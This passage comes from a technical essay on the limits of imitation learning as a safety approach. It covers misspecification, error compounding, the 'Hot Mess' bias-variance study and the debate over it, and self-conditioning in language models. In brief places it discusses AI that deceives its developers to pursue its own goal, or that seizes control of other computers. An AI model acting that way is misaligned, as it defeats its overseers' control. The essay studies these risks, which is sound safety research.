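Part of this follows directly from the algorithm. As long as the model that best approximates the human is in the top set, the imitator takes any action with at most the probability that model gives it. When the imitator doesn't act, the human does. So if a harmful action is very unlikely at some step under both the model and the human, it is also very unlikely under the imitator.

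It is hard to guarantee that the best approximation stays in the top set. When the true model is in the class, the proof works because a rival's weight relative to the true model's never rises on average. Suppose the human says yes two times in three. Each yes halves the relative weight of the 1/3 model and each no doubles it, so the average multiplier is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1. If the human instead says yes 60 percent of the time, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1, and the proof no longer works.

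In this small example the damage is limited. The probability that the 2/3 model drops out first rises from about 7 in 10¹⁵ to about 5 in a billion. But if the human says yes 51 percent of the time, the two models are almost equally good, and the better one drops out first in about 13 percent of cases.

A more serious problem is that the "best" model need not be the safest one available. If "best" means nearest in KL divergence, it is the model that predicts the human best on average. Suppose the driving program's class contains every policy that slows at a fixed share of vans, chosen at random. The policy that slows at 1 percent of them has an average log loss of 0.056 nats per van, compared with 0.69 for the policy that slows at half. After 100 vans, the data typically favor the 1 percent policy by more than 10²⁷ to 1. Yet it fails to slow for 99 out of 100 hidden children, while the other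 policy fails to slow for 50.

The conjecture may still be true in this case, because it applies only if the best approximation is safe. But to use it, engineers would have to show that the nearest model behaves safely in the situations where it differs from the human, and they cannot show this from its average score. If "best" instead means safest, the condition is easier to satisfy, but nothing in the training moves the imitator toward that model.

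A misspecified learner has to make some mistakes, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that it must interact with the environment to find out which ones are especially damaging to its performance. That is an unattractive way to learn if an imitator's mistakes could be catastrophic, and the researchers list safety among the reasons to keep interaction to a minimum.

### Next-token prediction can miss the best policy

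So far the concern has been that the best policy in the class may be unsafe. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that next-token prediction can also fail to find the best policy, even with unlimited data. They measure the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's and the demonstrator's distributions over whole sequences. Their basic result describes cases in which

best policy in the class: squared distance ≤ ε²

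policy that next-token prediction learns: squared distance of order min(1, ε²H) or more

Suppose ε² is 0.0001 and H is 10,000. Then the probability of any event under the best policy differs from its probability under the demonstrator by at most about one percentage point. But ε²H is 1, so, ignoring constants, the learned policy can be about as far from the demonstrator as the measure allows.

The proof uses an example with only two policies, which is easiest to follow with a story attached. A clerk writes texts of 10,000 letters, and each text has a colored heading. About 69 percent of headings are blue, one in 10,000 is red, and the rest are white. The clerk writes only a's under blue and white headings, and only b's under red ones. The learner has to choose between two imperfect policies:

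| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| What it gets wrong | Picks every letter at random under a red heading | Gets the first letter wrong one time in five under a blue heading |
| Share of texts with an error | 0.01 percent | 14 percent |
| Average logarithmic penalty per text | 0.69 nats | 0.15 nats |

Next-token prediction selects policy B, although B makes errors in about 1,400 times as many texts as policy A. Policy A scores badly because its penalty on a red text is about 0.69 nats for each of 10,000 letters, or 6,931 nats in total. The penalty for a single wrong sequence is applied at every letter, so it grows with the length of the text. More recordings do not help, because the penalties in the table are already averages over the whole population of texts.

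Whether this choice is bad for safety depends on which errors do harm, and neither Hellinger distance nor the next-token prediction loss measures that. Hellinger distance treats a text with one wrong letter much like a text with thousands. Next-token prediction yields the safer policy if a wrong first letter under a blue heading is harmless and a garbled red text is a disaster, but the more dangerous one if the first letter determines whether a valve opens.

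The error can exceed the best policy's by more than a factor of H. Next-token prediction gives an infinite penalty to any policy that assigns zero probability to something the demonstrator does even once in the data, however good the policy is elsewhere. Rohatgi and colleagues show that without a limit on such mismatches, next-token prediction can end up far from the demonstrator even when an excellent policy is available. With a limit, the ratio of its error to the best policy's grows roughly in proportion to H.

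### Better methods and their cost

The recordings contain enough information to avoid this problem. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt the ρ-estimator, a statistical method that compares policies in pairs. For each recorded sequence, it takes the ratio of the probabilities the two policies give to the whole sequence and converts it to a score between −1 and 1. It then picks the policy whose worst result against any other policy is best. In the clerk example, a red text counts against policy A by at most 1 point instead of 6,931 nats. Each blue text counts against policy B by only about 0.06 points, but there are almost 7,000 blue texts for every red one, so the method chooses policy A.

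With enough data, the squared distance for this method is at most a constant times the best in the class, whatever the horizon. The constant in the proof is 68, so if the best policy in the class has a squared distance of 0.0001, the method's is at most 0.0068. But the method has to find the policy with the best worst-case result when compared with each of the others, which is impractical for large model classes.

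Changing the loss function doesn't remove the dependence on H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that learns by adding up losses for individual steps can have an error of order H times the best policy's, even with unlimited data. The result also covers some interactive methods. But it applies most naturally when the learner has a separate policy for each step, whereas language models use the same parameters throughout. The theorem also doesn't show that the resulting error is large. In the example behind the proof, the best policy's squared distance from the demonstrator is only 2⁻ᴴ. For a horizon of 10,000, multiplying that by H still leaves a number with about 3,000 zeros after the decimal point. The error is large in the clerk example, but only for the logarithmic penalty.

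A completely different kind of algorithm might avoid the factor of H, so Rohatgi and colleagues also study what any fast algorithm could achieve. They use a simplified language model in which each token's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. Their result depends on a puzzle that cryptographers believe is hard. The task is to find a secret set of positions in a string of bits. Each clue consists of a random string and a statement of whether those positions contain an odd number of ones, but some of the statements are false. If the puzzle is as hard as believed, no fast algorithm can guarantee a constant factor for these language models, or even a factor that grows more slowly than every power of H. The result doesn't rule out a factor such as √H, which for 10,000 steps would be 100 instead of 10,000.

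One way around this hardness result is to give the learner the probabilities with which the demonstrator chooses each action. This is easy when a small language model imitates a large one, but people can't supply these probabilities because they don't know exactly how likely they are to choose each word.

These are all worst-case results, so we cannot use them to determine how much error a particular language model has. Rohatgi and colleagues also question whether their measure of misspecification is meaningful for models trained on internet text, since even the best model in the class may be far from the demonstrator. If it is, a model guaranteed to stay within some multiple of that distance could still be a poor imitator.

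Some experimental evidence suggests that misspecification matters in practice. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the error of behavior cloning depended strongly on the horizon in tasks where the learner could not observe the full state of the environment. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence in similar tasks when the model class contained the demonstrator. The newer paper suggests that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of horizon dependence than limited data.

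### Describing the human only in part

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, addresses misspecification by allowing hypotheses to be incomplete. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives an exact probability to every possible event, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, with no claim about which of them is right. For example, a hypothesis might be that the human says yes between 55 and 65 percent of the time, with everything else left open. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result over the set. For suitable classes of hypotheses, if one hypothesis in the class is true, the agent eventually does about as well as that hypothesis guarantees, even though no hypothesis describes the world completely.

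The querying imitator could apply this idea by using the lowest probability in the range for each action. It would then say yes with probability 0.55, no with probability 0.35, and ask the human the remaining 10 percent of the time. Both probabilities are below the human's true ones, so the caution that failed with the 1/3 and 2/3 models would still work. But the imitator would never stop asking unless it could learn a narrower range.

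The class must still contain a hypothesis that is true of the human. If it contains only ranges that exclude 60 percent, the original problem returns. A very wide range is safer but less useful. "The driver slows at between 0 and 100 percent of vans" is certainly true, but a program that used it would hand control to the driver at every van.

Another limitation is that infra-Bayesianism's main results are about agents with a known reward or loss, which determines the worst case. Pure imitation specifies no reward or loss, so it leaves the worst case undefined. The theory shows that useful guarantees are possible without an exact model of the world, but it has not produced a bound on the probability that an imitator causes an event the human would have avoided.

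## Telling systematic error from random error

The human in the earlier example says yes to 60 percent of requests, and the imitator that has stopped asking for help says yes to 66.7 percent. Nobody can identify any single yes as a mistake, because the human might have said yes to the same request. People do different things in the same situation on different days, and a good imitator has to vary as they do. If a driver brakes at nine out of ten amber lights, a program that imitates the driver well will also drive through some of them, so driving through one does not show an error.

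### When is an action an error?

Imitation error is a difference between two probability distributions in a given situation. For a situation s, let π(a|s) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a, and π̂(a|s) the probability that the imitator takes it. The imitation error in that situation is

e(s) = ½ Σ |π̂(a|s) − π(a|s)|

where the sum runs over all actions. This is the total variation distance between the two policies. For the yes-or-no imitator it is 0.067. In 1,000 requests, the imitator gives about 67 more yeses than the human would, but no inspection of the yeses can show which 67 are the surplus.

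An error of this kind can be detected only by counting how often the program takes an action, which can take a long time. Suppose a driver is known to drive through 10 percent of amber lights and the program drives through 11 percent. An observer has to watch the program at about 3,600 amber lights before the expected difference reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Detection is much easier when the demonstrator never takes the action. If the driver never runs red lights, seeing the program run one is enough to show that its policy is different.

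The error rate per step is the average of e(s) over the situations that come up in a task. A wrong step is one that belongs to the surplus, whether or not anyone can tell.

### Random, systematic, correlated and directional error

Error is random, in the sense that the simple safety argument needs, if it meets three conditions. The error e(s) is the same in every kind of situation, a wrong step at one point doesn't change the probability of a wrong step at another, and the wrong actions favor no particular outcome. Each of the other kinds of error breaks one of these conditions:

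- Systematic error recurs in the same kind of situation. There is a kind of situation in which e(s) is well above its average, and it is as high on the tenth visit as on the first. Repeated attempts do not average it out, because they all have the same fault.
- Correlated errors make one another more likely. If Wᵢ means that step i is wrong, then P(Wⱼ | Wᵢ) > P(Wⱼ). The two steps can belong to the same run or to two copies of the imitator.
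- Directional error pushes some quantity the same way. Choose a quantity, such as money spent, and compare its expected value under the two policies. The error is directional if the difference has the same sign wherever the policies differ.

These kinds of error overlap. An imitator that always overpays one supplier makes an error that is both systematic and directional, and two copies that handle the same invoice will both make it. Whether errors are directional also depends on which quantity is measured. A driving program might go too fast as often as too slow, but always drive too close to the kerb.

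### The same average in four arrangements

Suppose an imitator of a bookkeeper works through 1,000 invoices, so the horizon H is 1,000. The bookkeeper always treats the same invoice in the same way, which means that a wrong step is simply one where the imitator does something else. The average error rate is 0.1 percent per step, or one wrong invoice per run. The wrong steps could fall in at least four ways:

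| Arrangement | Where the wrong steps fall | Runs with at least one wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | Every invoice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, and the amount paid is too high as often as too low | 63 percent |
| Bad runs | In 1 percent of runs, an early slip leads the imitator to get a tenth of the invoices wrong, at random; all other runs are perfect | 1 percent |
| Blind spot | The imitator mishandles every invoice on which the supplier's bank details have changed, which is one in 1,000 | 63 percent |
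| Lean | As with independent errors, but every wrong amount is too high | 63 percent |

An average-loss test that scores a wrong step as 1 and a right step as 0 gives 0.001 in all four cases if the test is large enough. A small test can be misleading. If the errors are concentrated in bad runs, a test of 50 runs has a 60 percent chance of including no bad run, in which case the measured error rate would be zero.

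Behavior cloning's logarithmic penalty is somewhat more sensitive. If the imitator's errors are independent, it gives the bookkeeper's action a probability of 0.999 at every step, and the penalty is about 0.001 nats per step. If it instead has a blind spot at one invoice in 1,000, where it gives the right action a probability of only 1 percent, the penalty there is 4.6 nats, an average of 0.0046 per step. But independent errors at a rate of 0.46 percent would give the same score, so an engineer can't tell from the score which problem the imitator has.

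The engineer can tell the arrangements apart with other tests. Running the imitator again on the same invoices reveals a blind spot, because it makes errors on the same ones as before. Counting the wrong steps in each run, over enough runs, reveals bad runs, and comparing overpayments with underpayments reveals a lean. Each test requires the engineer to record information that is lost in the average. To find a lean, the engineer also has to know which quantity to look at.

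### Bias and variance

The most common way to separate repeatable error from scatter is the bias-variance decomposition. Suppose a person weighs 70 kg. One bathroom scale always reads 72. Another reads 68 half the time and 72 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, but averaging many readings gives the right weight only on the second scale. Bias is the difference between the average reading and the truth, and variance is the average squared distance of single readings from their own average:

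error = bias² + variance

For the first scale this is 4 + 0, and for the second it is 0 + 4.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies this decomposition to AI models to investigate whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal, which would appear as variance. The paper defines incoherence as variance divided by total error. Incoherence is 0 if a model makes the same error every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average and all of the error comes from variance.

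In the bookkeeping example, a right invoice scores 0, a wrong one scores 1, and the imitator attempts each invoice many times. With independent errors, the average score is 0.001, so the squared bias is 0.000001, the variance is 0.000999, and incoherence is 99.9 percent. With a blind spot, the imitator is always wrong on one invoice in 1,000 and always right on the others, so incoherence is zero. But bad runs also give 99.9 percent, because any given invoice goes wrong in only one run in 1,000. A lean gives the same figure. High incoherence therefore suggests that most of the error doesn't come from a blind spot, but the errors could still arrive together or all push the same way.

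Measuring the bias in dollars barely changes this. If every wrong payment is $100 too high, the expected overpayment is 10 cents per invoice, and bias accounts for only 0.1 percent of the squared error. But over a run of 1,000 invoices, the expected overpayment is $100, and bias accounts for half of the squared error. How random the errors look therefore depends on how many invoices are scored together.

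### What the Hot Mess study found

The study took place in the summer of 2025 as part of a fellowship program at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to write out their reasoning before they answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI that imitates humans.

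The tasks included hard science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), bugs in real software to fix (SWE-bench), and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version of the decomposition based on KL divergence, where bias is the divergence from the correct answer to the model's average prediction, and variance is the average divergence from that average to the individual predictions. A version based on squared error gave similar results.

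Incoherence rose with the length of reasoning, or with the number of actions, across all tasks and models. Harder questions usually come with longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each GPQA question at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but substantially more incoherent. They found the same pattern in software repair when they split attempts by number of actions. By contrast, a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

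Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest ones, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same incoherence at a given reasoning length, even though the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

### An imitator trained from scratch

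One experiment in the study comes much closer to pure imitation. The demonstrator was a hand-written program that walks downhill on a bowl-shaped function of four variables in steps of fixed length. The researchers recorded 20,000 walks of 4,096 steps each and wrote the positions and steps as strings of digits. They then trained small models, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, on most of the walks by next-token prediction. This is behavior cloning with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Each model then generated walks of 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points.

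Larger models ended closer to the bottom of the bowl, and their bias fell much faster than their variance, so incoherence rose with model size. It also rose with the number of steps, but it leveled off in the smaller models because at some point they could no longer follow the right path and got stuck, which reduced their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over long sequences.

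That reading is reasonable, but variance has an unusual meaning in this experiment. It is the spread of the end points across different starting points. The models always chose their most probable next token, so a model that starts twice from the same point should take the same path both times. By the definition above, these errors are systematic, since each one recurs whenever the model starts from the same place, but they count as variance here because they differ between starting points.

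A milder form of this problem affects the GPQA and MMLU results. The 30 attempts at each question used ten different sets of sample questions placed before it, with three attempts per set. If one set reliably triggers a wrong answer, the error counts partly as variance, even though it would recur every time that set was used. So a high incoherence score can include many small systematic errors that differ from each other.

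### The critics and the reply

RobertM (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the paper uses "incoherence" in a technical sense but draws conclusions that depend on the ordinary one. By the technical definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. He also objected to the paper's emphasis on larger models being more incoherent "in several settings", because he thought coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. In one test of Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. He pointed out that the small models trained from scratch missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, which is little evidence of whether a capable system would pursue a wrong goal.

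Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied in the comments. He apologized for the accompanying blog post, which he said was much hastier than the paper, and the team revised it. He defended the paper itself. He argued that developers work hard to reduce total error but put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance, so it is worth measuring what the remaining failures look like. A model that deceives its developers to pursue its own goal would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome they don't want. He also expects measured trends in small systems to predict the failures of advanced AI better than thought experiments do.

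On model size, Sohl-Dickstein said that incoherence clearly increased with intelligence in two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison. One was the experiment with models trained from scratch. The other was a survey in which five people ranked 60 entities, including AI models, animals and institutions, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how consistently they pursue a single goal. This is weak evidence, and the survey didn't measure variance. RobertM has the stronger argument here, and Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent in their revised blog post.

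The result on reasoning length is much stronger, and Sohl-Dickstein called it extremely robust. Its cause is less clear. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but suggests that it may come from the questions. A short argument can perhaps make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can make a case for almost any answer. Longer attempts would then vary more in their answers, whichever model produced them. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule out this explanation.

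*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes another explanation, which is that early instructions lose their influence as a task gets longer. This would matter for imitators because the errors that follow would share a cause and so be correlated. The post suggests testing this by repeating the relevant information just before the model decides, but reports no results.

### A small share can still be a large amount

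RobertM's best-known objection uses the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. He asked why the model's incoherence of nearly 100 percent should reassure anyone that it won't coherently work against his interests. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would put us in a much better position, because any bad behavior would be less likely to be consistent across copies or over time, unless training had directly taught the model a harmful goal.

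If RobertM's figure is the squared bias, his numbers almost exactly match the bookkeeping imitator's. Sohl-Dickstein's answer is right if the bookkeeping errors are independent, but wrong if they come in bad runs, with 100 wrong steps together, or if every error is an overpayment. The study's measure cannot distinguish these cases. Under RobertM's post, a commenter replying on behalf of the research team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The commenter added that the team had not studied whether errors within a single run are highly correlated.

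Bias can grow even as variance makes up a larger share of the error. Suppose squared bias and variance are both 0.10 on short tasks, but 0.15 and 0.45 on long ones. Incoherence rises from 50 to 75 percent even though bias gets worse. Similarly, on GPQA, both bias and variance were larger for questions that took more reasoning, but variance grew faster. For safety, the amount of bias matters more than its share of the error, because harmless random errors don't reduce the damage done by a harmful systematic one.

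Hägele and colleagues warn that if the training objective is flawed, the resulting bias could come to dominate as other errors shrink. The same could happen with the error floor of a misspecified imitator.

### Correct answers and human answers

The study measures bias relative to a correct answer and assumes the target contains no randomness. But an imitator's target is a person, who is sometimes wrong and often unpredictable.

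Suppose the right answer to some question is yes, and the human says yes 60 percent of the time. A perfect imitator also says yes 60 percent of the time, so its imitation error is zero. But if yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the imitator's squared bias against the correct answer is 0.16 and its variance is 0.24, so its total error is 0.40 and its incoherence is 60 percent. A model that always says yes has zero error by the study's measure but an imitation error of 0.4.

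The difference matters because the safety argument relies on the human's behavior, including the parts that no answer key covers. The bookkeeper may phone a supplier whenever its bank details change. If the new details are genuine, an imitator that pays without phoning gets the same result, so it gets full marks on a test that checks only the payment. Similarly, the software tests in SWE-bench check whether the repaired program works, not whether a careful human would have repaired it that way.

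To measure an imitator's bias relative to one person, researchers would need that person to answer the same question many times without remembering earlier answers, which people can't do. If the demonstrator is a group, researchers can ask many members the question once each, but this measures how far the imitator departs from the group, not from any one member.

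## Errors that repeat or build on one another across steps

In a long task, an imitator's action at one step affects the situation it faces at the next, so its errors can accumulate in two ways. One mistake may lead the imitator into an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more mistakes. Or it may repeat the same small mistake at every step, in familiar situations, until the combined effect is harmful.

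### How one mistake can cost a whole run

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the best-known bound on the damage from a first mistake, which grows with the square of the horizon. The derivation is simplest when the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and each step of the task carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε be the imitator's average error rate per step in the situations the demonstrator meets, which an engineer can measure on recordings.

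1. Until its first mistake, the imitator passes through the same situations as the demonstrator. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most its error rate at step t on the recordings.
2. After that mistake, the recordings may tell it nothing useful. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, and there are at most H of these.
3. The error rates at the H steps add up to Hε. Multiplying by the worst-case cost of H gives the bound

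expected cost of imitator ≤ expected cost of demonstrator + H²ε

A driving program can reach this limit on a trip of 1,000 steps that begins at a roundabout, where the driver always takes the second exit. The program takes the first exit on 1 percent of trips and drives perfectly on the rest. On recordings of the driver, it errs at one step in 100,000, or 0.01 steps per trip. But after a wrong exit it is on a road the driver never used, and it gets every remaining step wrong. So it averages 10 wrong steps per trip, which is exactly H²ε and 1,000 times the figure from the recordings.

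Mistakes sometimes cancel. Suppose a program logs the position of a valve that never moves by copying its previous entry, but on average writes the opposite once in 1,000 entries. After one slip, every entry is wrong until another slip reverses it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula from earlier work by Kääriäinen that fits this case. Over 1,000 entries, the program slips once on average, but the formula gives an average of 284 wrong entries.

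The horizon-free guarantee of Foster and colleagues is consistent with this, because it limits only the share of runs that depart from the demonstrator. That share is 1 percent in the roundabout example, but each of those runs can still have a loss of up to H. With an error floor, more recordings can't reduce the share to zero, and Rohatgi and colleagues showed that next-token prediction can amplify the floor.

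### When the imitator can recover

Most driving mistakes are milder than a wrong exit. If the program drifts 20 centimetres to the left, a competent driver could bring the car back within half a second. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell capture this with a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Their bound is

expected cost of imitator ≤ expected cost of demonstrator + uHε

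The bound comes from comparing a trip on which the program drives for t steps before handing over to the driver with one on which it drives for t + 1 steps. The extra step adds at most u times the probability that the program errs there. Adding up all H comparisons gives the bound.

If the driver needs five steps to undo a mistake, u is 5. With the same ε as before, the bound on steps lost to mistakes falls from 10 per trip to 0.05. If the mistake is taking the wrong exit, u can be as large as H, in which case the bound is no better than the old one.

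However, ε is now the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself gets into, which recordings of the demonstrator may not include. For example, if a human driver never drifts, the recordings won't show how to steer back from the verge. So even if the human could recover from the imitator's mistakes, the imitator needs to have learned to do so itself.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. The imitator drives, the human says what he would have done in each situation it reached, and the engineers retrain the imitator on all the data so far. After enough rounds, the extra cost grows in proportion to uH times the error of the best policy in the class, so misspecification still adds to the extra cost but no longer brings in a factor of H². DAgger requires the human to keep answering, and the half-trained imitator makes real mistakes while the engineers collect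 data.

### The three regimes

How badly errors compound depends on whether the model class contains the demonstrator and whether the demonstrator ever visits the situations the imitator reaches. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses these two conditions to define three regimes. In the paper, C is the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often the imitator visits a situation to how often the demonstrator does.

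| Regime | Is the demonstrator in the model class? | Does the demonstrator visit every situation the imitator reaches? | Extra cost of behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Yes, once the imitator has learned the demonstrator's policy | Falls to zero with enough data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally, so C is finite | At most uCHε or H²ε, whichever is smaller |
| Hard | No | No, so C is infinite | Up to H²ε |

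If the driving program spends 2 percent of its time on the verge and the driver spends 0.1 percent there, C is at least 20. With C at 20 and u at 5, the bound in the Goldilocks regime is one wrong step per trip. Spencer and colleagues show how to remove the factor C without asking the human anything new. They run the imitator in a simulator to find which situations it reaches, then correct the training for the difference between those situations and the recorded ones. This can't work in the hard regime, because there are no relevant recordings.

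Spencer and colleagues found that the popular benchmarks for imitation learning all belong to the easy regime, where plain behavior cloning does very well. They suspect that many real applications belong to the Goldilocks regime. That is plausible for a robot that bumps into things its demonstrator also occasionally bumped into. It is much less plausible for the situations that worry safety researchers, such as an easy opportunity to seize control of other computers, because few demonstrators have ever had one.

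### Exponential growth when actions are continuous

A steering angle is a number, and an imitator will almost never match the human's angle exactly. Nearly every step is therefore slightly wrong, so how fast the deviations grow matters more than how many steps are wrong. Counting wrong steps makes sense when a program chooses between distinct actions, such as braking and driving on. If a deviation in the car's position grows by 10 percent per step, one millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

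Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such growth can occur even under conditions that look favorable. Their main theorem assumes that the demonstrator's policy is smooth and deterministic. The physical system is stable, so the effect of any single disturbance shrinks exponentially, whether or not the demonstrator is in control. The learner has only recordings and doesn't know how the system responds to actions. Its policy must be smooth and depend only on the current state, and any noise it adds must have the same distribution in every state. For some systems that meet these conditions, the imitator's error when it acts is exponentially larger, as a function of H, than the error a learner could achieve in the situations the demonstrator encounters. This holds for every training method that uses only the recordings.

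The proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator, and gives the learner too little data to tell which system it is in. Each demonstrator's corrections stabilize its own system but destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate neither demonstrator well. A learner that imitates well will therefore apply destabilizing corrections in one of the systems. In a simulation of such a case, all the trained policies eventually did worse than leaving the controls at zero.

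The theorem does not apply to some common robotics techniques because they produce more complicated policies. With action chunking, the robot carries out a short sequence of actions without checking the result of each one. Diffusion policies generate actions from random noise and can be more random in some states than in others. In the simulation, diffusion policies did better than plain behavior cloning, and adding chunks of four or eight actions helped further.

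Plain behavior cloning also works if the recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states and the demonstrator's smooth policy keeps the system stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and more exploratory demonstrations as remedies. But if the system may be unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no method using only recordings can rule out exponential error growth.

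These results matter more for robots than for language models. Tokens are discrete, so a language model can match its demonstrator exactly, and in discrete tasks the known bounds on error grow at most polynomially with the number of steps.

### Copying one's own last action

Some imitators start a cascade of errors by basing each action on their previous ones. Drivers rarely change what they are doing from one tenth of a second to the next. If a driver switches between braking and accelerating every five seconds, a program that only repeats the last action will match the recordings at 98 percent of these steps, but once it brakes on the road, it will keep braking indefinitely.

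Spencer and colleagues trace reports of this problem to a 2006 steering system, followed by several self-driving projects in the late 2010s. In 2019, de Haan and colleagues explained it as causal confusion, in which the learner mistakes something that accompanies the expert's decision for its cause. One sign of this, they wrote, is that the learner performs worse in control when given more information, such as its own past actions. Their remedy used interventions to find which inputs cause the expert's choices.

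Spencer and colleagues dispute this diagnosis. They argue that the learner in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe everything that influenced the demonstrator, so there was no hidden cause. In their view, the problem was limited data and misspecification, and behavior cloning would have learned the right rule with unlimited, varied data and a model class that contained the demonstrator. They agree, though, that a hidden cause would produce poor performance even with unlimited data.

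For imitators of humans, that concession may matter more than the dispute, because humans constantly act on things the learner can't see. In the earlier example, the driver slows down because he remembers a child behind a van. A program that sees only the van and the last action can infer from recent braking that a child is probably there. This inference is correct on the recordings, where the driver did the braking, but when the program is in control, its own braking is not evidence of a child. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because if the program fails to brake at first, it will treat this as a sign that the road is clear and keep going.

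Cohen and colleagues' querying imitator has some protection against this, because only the human's choices affect how much weight it gives each model. A language model trained by next-token prediction lacks this protection. It learns to continue text that people wrote, then applies the same rule to its own output.

### Language models that see their own errors

If a text contains three arithmetic mistakes, its author is probably careless, and a good predictor should assign a higher probability to a fourth. An imitator that has made three mistakes of its own would then be more likely to make another. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect, which they call self-conditioning, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

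In one experiment, researchers gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, which had 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

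Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, so wrong totals carried forward could not have caused this drop. To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. If length alone were the problem, accuracy at that turn would be the same whatever the share of errors.

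Both mattered. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, but larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, even in the largest models, so scale did not solve self-conditioning.

In this task, Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of errors in their earlier answers, even when all of those answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task instead of producing a likely continuation of the text. Another possible reason is that the models no longer had access to their reasoning from earlier turns and worked out each new turn afresh. The first explanation would be awkward for the safety argument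 from imitation, because the fix would come from the kind of training that imitation was meant to avoid.

Simpler fixes had mixed results. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this is possible only in tasks where older information doesn't matter. Asking models to recheck their previous total helped some early on, but this used up the space available for text, and some reasoning models made arithmetic errors while checking.

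The researchers also read annotated failures of AI agents on more realistic tasks. They judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33 percent on a simulated shopping site and 48 percent on household tasks described in text. They caution that deciding which steps count as correct in such tasks is subjective.

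### Does reasoning cure it?

A follow-up, *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the cure is incomplete. The researchers showed 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told the models to check them, and asked for a new solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. In a puzzle where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, one wrong solution reduced accuracy from 78 to 42 percent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and from 78 to 43 percent for Qwen3-32B. The strongest models lost much less accuracy. On sets of 10 to 21 competition problems, GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro at most about 4.

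Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In the number puzzle, their new answers were still structurally closer to the wrong solution than answers written without seeing it. These errors are correlated in the sense defined earlier, because a second attempt tends to fail in the same way as the first.

The wrong solutions came from a few selected models, so most of the study did not test how models respond to their own mistakes. In the one experiment that did, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own solutions and its accuracy declined with each round, while a majority vote among independent attempts steadily improved.

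The two studies may disagree because their tasks differ. The reasoning models in the addition task did not refer back to their earlier answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues made their models study the wrong solution. An agent on a long project usually has to build on its earlier work, so its situation is closer to the second case.

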